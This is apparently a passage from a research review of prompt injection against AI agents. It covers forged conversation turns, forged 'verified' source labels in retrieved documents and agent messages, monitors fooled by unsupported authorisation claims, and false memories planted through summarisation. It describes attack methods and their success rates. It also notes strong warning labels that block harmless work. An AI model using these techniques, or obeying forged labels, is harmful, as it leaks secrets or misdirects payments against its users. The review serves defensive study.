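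They used two kinds of conversation. For misleading content, they took real agent conversations and merged several consecutive messages into one without markers between them, so a tool message might contain a passage from a user. For fake structure, they filled every message with random web text so that its style revealed nothing about the sender. They then added imitation markers and role names.

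Models differed in which cue misled them. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. A forged turn that sounds like a user and has imitation markers exploits both weaknesses, which helps explain why such turns work on so many models.

Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they worded the question, so these profiles may not be stable traits. The two error rates also aren't quite comparable, because for fake structure the researchers tried several marker styles on each model and reported the rate for the most effective one, so that figure is closer to a worst case.

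### Evidence against style alone

According to Edelman and colleagues, Ye and colleagues propose that models judge roles by style alone. Ye and colleagues actually make a slightly weaker claim, that style is the dominant cue but position and plain statements about the speaker also count.

The strict version is wrong for most models tested. It can't explain why identical text became much less effective on most models without its reserved tokens in Zhan and colleagues' encoding experiment. Even Qwen3-8B, the exception in that experiment, responded to the spelling of the markers, which is a structure cue. In "Who Said What", fake markers also misled models about who sent random web text, which had no style to imitate.

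In their own test of ordinary agent injections, Ye and colleagues also varied structure. They hid the same command, word for word, in web pages and surrounded it with 212 different frames, including plain statements of who was speaking and message headers from other companies' models. They applied the probes only to the command. Frames that presented the command as coming from a user made up 24% of the set, but all of the top 5% when ranked by the probability that the command was user text. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probabilities and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

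That result supports a broader form of role confusion, in which a model combines many cues that an attacker can imitate, rather than one specific to style. The probe readings also predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each frame claimed, so they captured more than whether a frame mentioned a user.

### How much the genuine role counts

A model might attribute text correctly and still obey the wrong source. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied this by keeping the text of conflicting instructions fixed and changing how they reached the model. In one scenario, instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different capitalisation style, and a program checks which style the model used. The study covered 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families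 and almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

The position of a line had a large effect on whether models followed it. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When each line had its own message, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Moving an instruction from the system message to the user's message usually changes its position too, so what looks like an effect of role could be an effect of position.

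Laddha and colleagues compared an operator's policy in the real system message with the same labelled text in a user message, with the policy first in both cases. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy won less often in the real system message in every model, by 6 to 49 points. This may be partly because the chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system message. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which used no such tools.

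The genuine role helped the gpt-oss models in other cases. When the policy came last, they followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a developer message, and in 54% to 63% if it was labelled text in a user message. OpenAI trained these models to rank developer messages above user messages, and this result suggests the training partly worked. The Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever message came later. They followed a policy at the start of the system message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines.

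Laddha and colleagues recorded which instruction a model followed, not who it thought was speaking, and they didn't test forged turns. Their results do show that obedience is an unreliable measure of attribution. A Qwen 3 model that obeys an instruction in a tool result may have mistaken the tool for the user, or it may just have followed the latest instruction.

### Shortcuts learned in training

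Training against attacks can also teach the wrong rule. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. They then tested it with system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests, plus a line cancelling that restriction. The line should have no effect in a user's message, but should count in the system prompt because it comes from the developer. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with the line in the user's message and 99.2% with it in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so it was more sensitive to role before the training. A test with attacks only in user messages would not have shown this.

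To look for the rules that models learn, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message set a task, and the user's message was text to process that could also be read as an instruction. They kept attacks out of the training data so that the models couldn't succeed by memorising them.

The first shortcut was relying on the type of task. Llama treated familiar tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared, and swapping the contents of the system and user messages barely changed its output. After Wang and colleagues added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of one set of attacks that tried to extract the system prompt, up from 33%.

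This exposed a second shortcut, closeness to the start of the text. When Wang and colleagues inserted a few general sentences before the main instruction, accuracy on a simple test attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens, or changing only the position numbers that the model receives with the tokens, also made it follow the instruction less reliably. The model had learned to treat the earliest text as the system's. More varied training examples again reduced the problem, but a third shortcut could still remain.

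Training the vectors of the role markers helped little. On the same extraction attacks, without the swapped examples, it raised Llama's resistance from 33% to 35%, whereas leaving a gap in the position numbers between system and user text raised it to 62%. Wang and colleagues suspect that markers are a weak signal because models see few of them in pretraining. Zhan and colleagues found that reserved tokens had a strong effect, but they tested whether a forged boundary helps an attacker, while Wang and colleagues tested whether a genuine boundary stops a model from obeying the text after it.

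### From content to structure

Edelman and colleagues reproduced this kind of shift in a toy two-layer transformer trained on artificial conversations. User and tool messages consisted of random tokens from two different distributions. The assistant's replies came from a third distribution after a user message and a fourth after a tool message, so the network had to identify whether the last message came from the user or a tool to predict the reply.

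Training had three phases. In the first, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens. The second phase used clean conversations with reserved markers. The third added attacks in which a message contained content that belonged to a different role, and paired each attack with the correct response. No phase included fake markers inside a message.

After the second phase, the network handled clean conversations almost perfectly and ignored fake markers, but misleading content fooled it. Its attention went almost entirely to nearby content. After the third phase, it resisted misleading content, but fake markers fooled it. Its attention had moved to role names, and it did not distinguish real markers from fake ones. Attacks that combined misleading content with fake markers worked almost as well after the third phase as before it.

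The group then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B on the "Who Said What" task, one against misleading content and one against fake markers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on attacks absent from the training data.

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
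| Fake markers, Qwen's own format | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fake markers, other formats | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each version learned to resist new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but gained little resistance to other kinds. Training against misleading content gave no protection against imitations of Qwen's own markers. The experiment did not test the obvious remedy of training a version on both kinds. Edelman and colleagues accept that more training data may stop the forgeries they studied, but they doubt that adding cases guarantees that a model will learn a robust rule.

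They suggest that the same process could explain why frontier models resist many older injections and still accept forged turns. Gemini 3.6 Flash fits this account because it rarely falls for misleading content but does fall for fake structure. But the experiment tested finished models, so it can't show that training against content-based attacks produced that pattern.

### What a probe can establish

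The case for role confusion depends heavily on probes, and a probe can be accurate just because features of the prompts predict the outcome. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict whether it would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted. The best probe was 97% accurate, but a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the prompts was already 80% accurate. The activations therefore added 17 points over that baseline, compared with 47 points over chance.

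Ye and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by training their probes on identical passages. But they accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, where style and tags agree, and this requirement may favour probes that respond to style. The readings show that a reasoning-like style and a reasoning tag shift the activations in overlapping ways. They don't prove that the model has a single internal signal for "this is my reasoning".

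A probe reading also doesn't necessarily match the authority a model gives to text. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation, their probe on gpt-oss-20b gave it only about a 5% probability of being system text. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. Yet in Laddha and colleagues' tests, the gpt-oss models usually obeyed a developer message that came last. The two studies used different messages and roles, so they don't directly conflict, but text can apparently keep its authority late in a conversation.

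Probe scores correlate with successful attacks, including on newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, compared with 63% and 76% for failed attacks, where chance is 50%. Measuring how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better, at 95% and 89%. Misattribution could cause both signals, or both could simply accompany compliance with the attack.

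Testing for a cause requires changing the activations and observing what the model does. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen-2.5-7B in *Readable Before Actionable*. Their probes could distinguish a command the user wanted carried out from the same command quoted as data, even without relying on quotation marks or similar surface features. The researchers then took the direction in the activations that separates the two cases and swapped the component along it between prompts that called for different tools. In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, although probes could already detect the role there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of choices. In a separate test on controlled tasks, weakening the activations along this direction lowered attack success from 46% to 26%, which is evidence that the direction influences behaviour in this small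 model.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a direction can be good for reading a signal but poor for controlling it. Three standard ways of fitting a probe all separated the outcomes but found very different directions in the activations. The researchers then pushed the activations along various directions to try to make the model follow the system message more often in four types of conflict. The direction that separated the outcomes best raised compliance only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four weaker probes, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53%.

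## Forged source labels in documents and messages

A forged turn works only if the model mistakes one speaker for another. A fraudster can also make false claims about the text without changing who appears to be speaking. Suppose a short block above the new bank details in the supplier's email is formatted like a record from the company's own software and states that the accounts department has verified the details. The agent may correctly treat the message as an email and still save the account as confirmed.

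The block is a *forged source label*, untrusted text that labels itself "verified", "internal" or "approved for release", for example. Unlike a forged turn, which imitates a message from someone with authority, a forged label makes content look as if someone with authority has already handled it. The label doesn't have to contain a command, because the user may later ask for the action the attacker wants to influence. When the finance manager asks the agent to pay the month's invoices, the label affects which account gets the money. A rule against obeying commands in tool output, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should trust the label.

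### Why filters for commands miss labels

Many injection filters look for the wording of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, counted the cues in command-style attacks and in forged labels, which imitate metadata such as a document's source or review status. The command-style attacks had an average of 3.25 command cues and no metadata cues. The forged labels had an average of 5.67 metadata cues and no command cues.

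Zhu then tested both sets against two detectors. A DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the command-style attacks but only 2.0% of the forged labels. Without a detector, the commands made the target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reveal a secret in 30.0% of trials, compared with 20.5% for the labels. The labels both evaded the DeepSeek detector and extracted the secret in 20.2% of trials, compared with 7.1% for the commands. A Gemini detector flagged 68.2% of the labels and every command.

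Detectors can also miss injections that do contain an instruction. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors gave a harmless-sounding instruction hidden in a document scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. Two of them were versions of Prompt-Guard-2, whose score depended on how harmful the request sounded and hardly at all on where it appeared. Status labels usually sound harmless too, so these two detectors may also miss them.

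A better detector can't fully solve this problem, because a forged label can be identical to a genuine one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes the same point about false memories, using the example of an assistant's notes that record the wrong number of Spotify playlists. The false note looks like a true one, and a program that scans only the text can't check it against the facts.

Models can have the same blind spot as filters. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) compares three fake compliance alerts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read on web pages with the same styling. Two ordered the agent to update a record, and the model challenged both, although it repeated the attacker's value in one warning. The third only stated that a system fingerprint did not match, and the model included this false finding in a report addressed to a vice-president. Wei and colleagues conclude that phrasing decides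 whether the model's defences activate, but the three alerts also differed in content, so they can only illustrate that claim.

### Labels inside retrieved documents

Zhu tested forged labels in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The attacker can write text the system may retrieve, such as part of a wiki page or support ticket, but can't change the system prompt, the model, the search software or the user's question. One retrieved document contains a made-up password or access key, and the system prompt forbids the model from revealing exact values of this kind. The user asks for a configuration line that includes that value. The attacker writes a label suggesting that the value is official, verified or cleared for quotation.

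The *unsafe disclosure rate* (UDR) is the share of responses that reproduce all or part of the secret. Zhu compared each attack with a *defended baseline*, which has the same model, question, document and safety instruction but no forged label. The effect of the label is the difference:

$$\text{Lift} = \text{UDR}(\text{label}) - \text{UDR}(\text{defended baseline})$$

When the user asked only for a diagnosis or summary, models often gave a safe answer whatever the label claimed. When the user pressed for an exact copy, forged labels raised the disclosure rate from 0.5% to 28.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 53.0% to 91.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On Gemini 3.1 Pro Low, a label presenting the text as official raised the rate from 0% to 10.5%. Most conditions had 200 trials.

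In a second experiment, Zhu compared forged labels with command-style injections. For each kind of attack, the table gives the average disclosure rate across the attack texts and the rate for the most effective text, both in percent.

| Model | Average, labels | Average, commands | Best, labels | Best, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7 | 72.8 | 98.0 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
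| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5 | 30.0 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The high rates are partly due to models that reveal the secret even without a forged label. In a related test, GLM-4.7 did so in 99.0% of trials, so its 96.7% rate with forged labels is not evidence that the labels work. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are more informative because its baseline was close to zero. Removing every command from the attack reduced its average success on that model by about a third. GPT-5.5 resisted almost every attack.

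The attacker also needs the label and the secret to reach the model together. When the search software matched keywords and split documents into paragraphs, the disclosure rate on DeepSeek V4 Pro reached only 3.0%, probably because the splitting often separated the label from the secret. With a search method that also compared meanings, the rate was between 27% and 47%.

### Which labels worked

A label's meaning mattered more than its presence. On Qwen3.5-397B, the defended baseline was 68.0%. The rate rose to 91.5% with a label stating that disclosure was allowed, 85.5% with one presenting the text as an administrator's manual, and 83.5% with one calling the text a trusted reference. A nonsense label (69.0%) and a label forbidding quotation (67.0%) made almost no difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro Low, the rate was 0% or 1% with most labels, but 13.5% with an "official note" label.

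Much of the forged labels' effect may come from the permission they give rather than from their resemblance to metadata. Zhu also tested a mild permission to quote with no metadata cues. It raised disclosure by 17.5 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 36.0 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 20.5 and 29.8 points for the forged labels.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tests a single status word more cleanly. The models were *monitors*, which approve or refuse another agent's proposed actions. Hu described 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Each came with no claim about authorisation, a plain statement that the action was authorised, or the same statement marked "VERIFIED". No version contained evidence of authorisation.

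| Monitor | No claim | Plain claim | Marked "VERIFIED" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

The plain claim, which the PIAtlas taxonomy would class as social engineering, raised approval a great deal, and the tag, a form of structural spoofing, added almost nothing. The tag had a larger effect on plainly harmful requests. On 754 harmful requests from the WildGuard benchmark, nine open-weight monitors approved an average of 15.6% with no claim, 29.8% with an unsupported claim and 36.5% with a claim marked as verified. Most of these monitors are small or older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

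### Separating documents from policy

Zhu also tested *channel separation*, in which the prompt keeps system text and documents apart and tells the model that labels inside a document are data and can't change the system's policy. This lowered the disclosure rate on DeepSeek V4 Pro from 19.0% to 0.2% for forged labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% for commands. A general warning was less reliable. On Qwen3.5-397B, it raised the average disclosure rate from 85.4% to 93.5%, possibly by drawing attention to the secret.

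Separation reduced leaks less in models that leaked easily. In the semantic search set-up, the leak rate with separation fell to 20.5% on Qwen3.5-397B, from 98.0% for the most effective label, but was still 75.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 91.5% on GLM-4.7.

Zhu tested whether models track who wrote a label by putting the same claim of authority in different places. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low revealed a secret in 87.0% of trials when the claim was in the system's text and in none when it was in the document. This difference is appropriate because the system has the authority to permit disclosure. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the secret in 15.0% of trials when the claim was in the system's text and in 25.0% when it was in the document, but never when the document presented the claim as a quotation.

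Zhu interprets the effect of forged labels as a failure of source attribution, in which the model treats a document's claim as if it came from the system. The quotation result supports this. But the document's claim was more persuasive to DeepSeek V4 Pro than the system's own, which misattribution alone would not explain. Something else, perhaps the label's closeness to the secret, must also contribute.

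The Gemini results also varied between runs. In one test with LangChain, a common framework for building such systems, the "official" label produced no disclosures at first and a 29.0% disclosure rate in a rerun. Zhu accessed several models through compatible services, not always directly from the vendor, so rates for a named model may not hold for other deployments of it.

### Forged senders in messages between agents

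An agent can also receive requests from other agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for such messages, puts the sender's credentials in the network connection rather than in the message body. The receiving agent's model therefore can't verify the sender from the text it reads. Agent software may add a label in ordinary words warning the model that the message came from outside.

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested how well these warnings work when the sender lies. The remote agent asked its target to install and run a tool that would steal a decoy file. The experiment had four conditions, combining two kinds of label with two versions of the message. The receiving software added either a weak label, stating only that the message came through A2A, or a strong one, which identified the sender and called it untrusted. The strong label was also backed up by a statement in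 the system prompt. The attacker either left the message unchanged or added one line claiming that it came directly from the user.

Each condition had 300 trials across three agent programs (Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes) and five models from Chinese developers. The main measure was the *semantic breach rate*, the share of trials in which the model did not fully refuse the malicious request, even if the agent's software later blocked the theft. The table gives this rate in percent, with 100 trials per entry. Hermes has no unlabelled result because it adds the strong label itself.

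| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged sender | Strong label | Strong label, forged sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 49 | 13 | 52 |
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 86 | 28 | 23 |
| Hermes | – | 72 | 71 | 34 | 52 |

When the attacker did not forge the sender, the strong label lowered breaches by 61 percentage points on Claude Code and 56 on OpenClaw. Forging the sender cancelled much of this benefit on Claude Code, raising breaches under the strong label from 13% to 52%, but made no significant difference on OpenClaw.

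Han summarises the overall effect with an *odds ratio*. If a breach has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 25% means odds of one to three. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. Here the question is whether forging helps the attacker more against a strong label than against a weak one, so the calculation compares two odds ratios:

$$\text{Interaction OR} = \frac{\text{odds}(\text{strong, forged})\,/\,\text{odds}(\text{strong, authentic})}{\text{odds}(\text{weak, forged})\,/\,\text{odds}(\text{weak, authentic})}$$

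Averaged over the three programs, forging raised the breach rate from 25.0% to 42.3% under the strong label, which multiplies the odds of a breach by about 2.2. Under the weak label, the rate rose from 61.0% to 68.7%, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. The ratio of these two multipliers is about 1.6, and a ratio of 1 would mean that forging helps equally against both labels. Han's statistical model, which also accounts for which program and model ran each trial, estimates the ratio at 2.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.98, so the extra help against the strong label could be slight or large.

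Even with a forged sender, the strong label still helped on average, with a breach rate of 42.3% compared with 68.7% under the weak label. The interaction ratio of 2.10 does not mean that forged messages succeeded twice as often. The strong label's effect on forged messages also differed sharply between programs. It lowered breaches by 63 points on OpenClaw but gave no benefit over the weak label on Claude Code. The programs differ in their prompts, permissions and placement of the label, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

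The size of the strong label's benefit is also uncertain, because Han did not test the unlabelled condition on the same day as the others. In a smaller experiment that alternated unlabelled and weakly labelled trials within one day, the weak label lowered breaches by 10 points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, versus 15 and 32 in the main comparison. Neither same-day difference was statistically significant, and Han did not compare the strong label with the unlabelled condition in this way.

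Strong labels can also block legitimate work. When a remote agent asked Claude Code to register a harmless calculator service, adding the label lowered the completion rate from 100% to 0% with GLM-5.3 and from 95% to 15% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenClaw completed every harmless task with or without the label.

### What makes a warning label work

In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) examined the wording and position of labels within a single agent. The attacker had planted a tool that was presented as a computer status reporter but stole data, and an ordinary user request could lead the agent to call it. Without a label, the breach rate was 90.6%. Adding a label to the tool's description, with instructions for the model to read the tool's code before using it and to refuse if it couldn't, lowered the rate to 9.4%.

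The label's position had a fairly small effect. In tests on Claude Code, with 60 trials per position, the breach rate was 13.3% (eight breaches) with the label in the system prompt, 10.0% (six) in the tool's description and 1.7% (one) in the user's message. Without a label, the same program had a breach rate of 100%.

Wording mattered far more. When Han replaced the label with a placebo of the same length and format that did not ask the model to verify anything, the breach rate was 96.7%. A shorter label that asked the model to verify only the tool's origin did little better, at 86.7%. The useful part of the original label was the instruction to inspect the code and refuse by default. In the trials of messages between agents, the strong label also combined a statement about the sender with warnings, so those trials can't show how much the statement contributed.

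Attackers can counter a genuine label with a forged one. In another condition, Han planted a false memory stating that the user had already approved the tool and that it needed no further review. With the genuine label still in place, the breach rate rose from 9.4% to 61.7%, ranging from 16.7% on GLM-5.3 to 90.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Adding a statement before the memory that past records were unverified and gave no authorisation reduced the overall rate to 4.4%. The label and the memory were both text in the prompt, and which one prevailed depended on the model and the wording.

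### Whether a tool result adds authority

An agent may save an unchecked guess in its notes and retrieve it days later as a tool result with a record number. If that format makes the guess more convincing, the software has in effect added a false source label, even though no attacker was involved.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the prompt contained a false code. In the first study, the model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result and in none of 22 usable trials when it came in an earlier assistant message. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 for the tool result and 0 of 24 for the assistant message.

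This is only weak evidence that the tool format adds authority, because the comparison was with an assistant's unsupported statement. The instructions had also asked the model to retrieve a record, which only the tool result provided. In a third study, Bronder announced two records in advance and put both in the final user message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in 60 of 60 when the ordinary text did. The false code therefore didn't need the tool format to be adopted, and the format gave no measurable advantage. But both rates were too close to 100% to establish that the two formats are equally persuasive.

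A more cautious label did not help either. In the first study, Bronder also wrapped the tool result in extra fields, including one that marked the record as unchecked. The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, the wrapper reduced correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The wrapper changed ten fields at once, so these results can't be attributed to the word "unchecked" alone.

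The task gave the model no reason to doubt the record, so following it was not necessarily a mistake. In a separate run where the model could check the code with a reliable tool, it did so in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time.

### Authority labels on real websites

Companies have already tried to plant trust labels in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures cover all attempts, whether or not the assistant complied.

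These prompts contain a command, so a filter could catch them when the user clicks. But if the assistant obeys, its memory will contain only the claim that the company is trustworthy. In later sessions, the assistant could mistake that claim for the user's own preference.

Some web pages also contain text that presents them as authoritative. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, and added results from two other search services. On 540 pages of a single website, they found text that called the page the authoritative source on its topic and told AI systems to trust no other. The text also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so it combined a forged label with an ordinary injection.

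Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, and 99% of the cases they confirmed tried to override the model's task directly. A page that only called itself "verified" would not have matched, so labels without commands could be more common than this scan suggests. When they tested injections from the web on 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

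## Lost labels: when a model rewrites untrusted text

A forged label gives a text a false source, but losing a true label can mislead an agent just as badly. Labels are usually lost when a model rewrites what it has read. This happens routinely in agents with long-term memory, whose software has a model condense each session into short notes and then adds the relevant notes to the prompts of later sessions.

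### How an email becomes user history

In the supplier example, the agent can see where the email came from when it reads it, but a model acting as the *memory writer* then condenses the session into a note. The note may keep the new account number without mentioning the email, or present the number as part of the company's procedure for paying this supplier. When the finance manager later asks the agent to pay the invoice, the software retrieves the note because it concerns the same supplier, and the agent reads a stranger's claim as part of the company's own history.

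The later session can't repair this, because the text and its source were together only when the writer produced the note. A record of where something came from is usually called its *provenance*. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes provenance as usually the first thing lost when a summary merges many episodes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, compare the problem to failures of source monitoring, psychologists' term for the ability to distinguish something observed from something inferred or imagined. A model has little basis for making that distinction when its memory is stored as plain text.

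The loss can have three causes. An attacker may word a text so that the model rewriting it attributes it to the user. The model may also lose the source of an honest text or mix in its own guesses. Min and Chen (2026) found in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* that agents can't tell which entries in a session summary came from the environment and which the summariser inferred. Finally, ordinary program code may discard the source. A better model might help with the first two causes but not the third.

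### One task writes the note, another uses it

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, split the process into two tasks so that they could measure the writing and the use of a note separately. In Task A, the agent receives a set of observations $O_A$, such as web pages, emails and tool results, some of which the attacker controls. A memory writer $C$ turns them into memories:

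$$M = C(O_A)$$

In Task B, the agent gets a new request and the software retrieves some of the memories, $R_B \subseteq M$. The agent may then propose an action, such as making a payment, sending an email or changing a password. The attacker has no access to the memory store or the system prompt. An attack succeeds if the planted memory alone leads to a high-risk action that neither the Task B request nor a recorded confirmation authorised.

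In one example, a web page mentions a numbered workflow and suggests resuming it in future tasks of a certain type. The memory writer records this as the user's own workflow. The note contains no suspicious wording, and its only error is this misattribution.

Xu and colleagues used six small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, as memory writers. They prompted the models to write a helpful memory but did not ask them to track how trustworthy each source was. The results therefore show what these models do by default. Xu and colleagues tested separately whether the models could preserve sources on request.

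They report two rates, which the table gives in percent for 30 synthetic cases and 96 cases built from AgentDojo's tools. The *laundering rate* is the share of malicious cases in which the note presents outside content as user history, as support for a workflow or as something like a confirmation. The *attack success rate* is the share in which the agent carried out the unauthorised action in Task B.

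| Memory writer | Synthetic, laundered | Synthetic, attack succeeded | AgentDojo, laundered | AgentDojo, attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7 | 26.7 | 95.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 56.7 | 100 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 93.3 | 100 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0 | 80.0 | 96.9 | 5.2 |

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

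When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, only 8 of the 96 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but 95 of the 96 notes had lost the label marking their source as untrusted. The attack success rate alone would make the memory look fairly safe.

When Xu and colleagues stored the raw text instead of a summary, all 96 attacks succeeded. The summaries must therefore have lost something that most of the attacks needed, perhaps an exact address or account number. This loss protected the user by chance, since the model that wrote the summaries dropped some details along with the source but did not identify the content as untrusted.

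The success rate depends heavily on circumstances. Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same laundering rate as the 3B model, but attacks on it succeeded about six times as often. Xu and colleagues then put notes from the same run into a working memory store and had Task B propose the risky action every time. All 94 attacks succeeded, compared with 49% in the main test. Because this test left out the agent's own choice of action, 100% is not a realistic rate, but it shows that nothing in the notes would have stopped the action.

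A test of agent memory needs both the attack success rate and the laundering rate. The attack success rate describes one later task, but a laundered note stays in memory and can affect many others. The laundering rate doesn't measure harm, since a note with the wrong source may never influence a decision.

### Why filtering the finished note fails

Xu and colleagues tested a filter that searched each finished note for signs of where its content came from before the agent used it. The filter did not change the attack success rate in any of the four settings they tested. The rate stayed at 86.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and 100% for Llama-3-8B on the synthetic cases, at 8.3% for Qwen2.5-3B on AgentDojo, and at 100% on cases they derived from recorded AgentDojo runs.

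The filter failed because the writer had already removed what it was looking for. Suppose the user's statement $o_u$ and a web page's statement $o_w$ lead to the same note:

$$C(o_u) = C(o_w) = m$$

Any filter that reads only $m$ must then either block both cases or allow both, however capable the model behind it is.

Filters that look for other warning signs had similar problems. With Qwen2.5-14B as the writer, a filter that searched for typical injection phrases left attack success on the synthetic cases at 93.3%, the same as with no filter. Another, which searched for risky content such as web addresses, payments and deletions, lowered attack success to 20.0% but also blocked half of the actions that users had actually confirmed. On a second set of attacks with more indirect wording, it blocked nothing, and 93.3% of the attacks succeeded.

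The software therefore has to record where the text came from before the model can discard that information. Xu and colleagues propose doing this with labels that the platform holds and the software checks before any high-risk action.

### Planted memories in newer models

Larger models can also store an outsider's claim as a fact about the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a deliberate attack on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack used text in a document to make the assistant remember something false about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain address. When it works, the claim is relabelled, because the memory attributes the document's claim to the user. An automated search optimised the wording, and a single template had to work across many documents and false memories.

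When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar traits in 99.8% of trials, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For memories meant to influence later actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The optimised wording made a large difference, since a simpler attack that put the claim in a fake user review worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of trials with the first kind of memory and never on Sonnet 4.6.

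Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages separately by placing false memories directly in the store. When a new request was related to the false memory, the memory software retrieved it 90% to 98% of the time, and it then influenced the assistant in 42% to 89% of sessions, depending on the model and the kind of memory. The software rarely retrieved it for unrelated requests. Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored a false memory about actions, but when one was already in the store, the model acted on it in 60% of related agent tasks. A model's caution when writing memories doesn't carry over to reading them, because it can no longer see the document the memory came from.

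Storage doesn't always lead to harm, however. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a tool result and followed it through a series of later tasks in five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least part of the instruction entered memory, the percentage of later tasks in which the software retrieved it, and the percentage in which the agent carried it out. The last column is for instructions that an automated search adapted to each memory system.

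| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Carried out | Carried out, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
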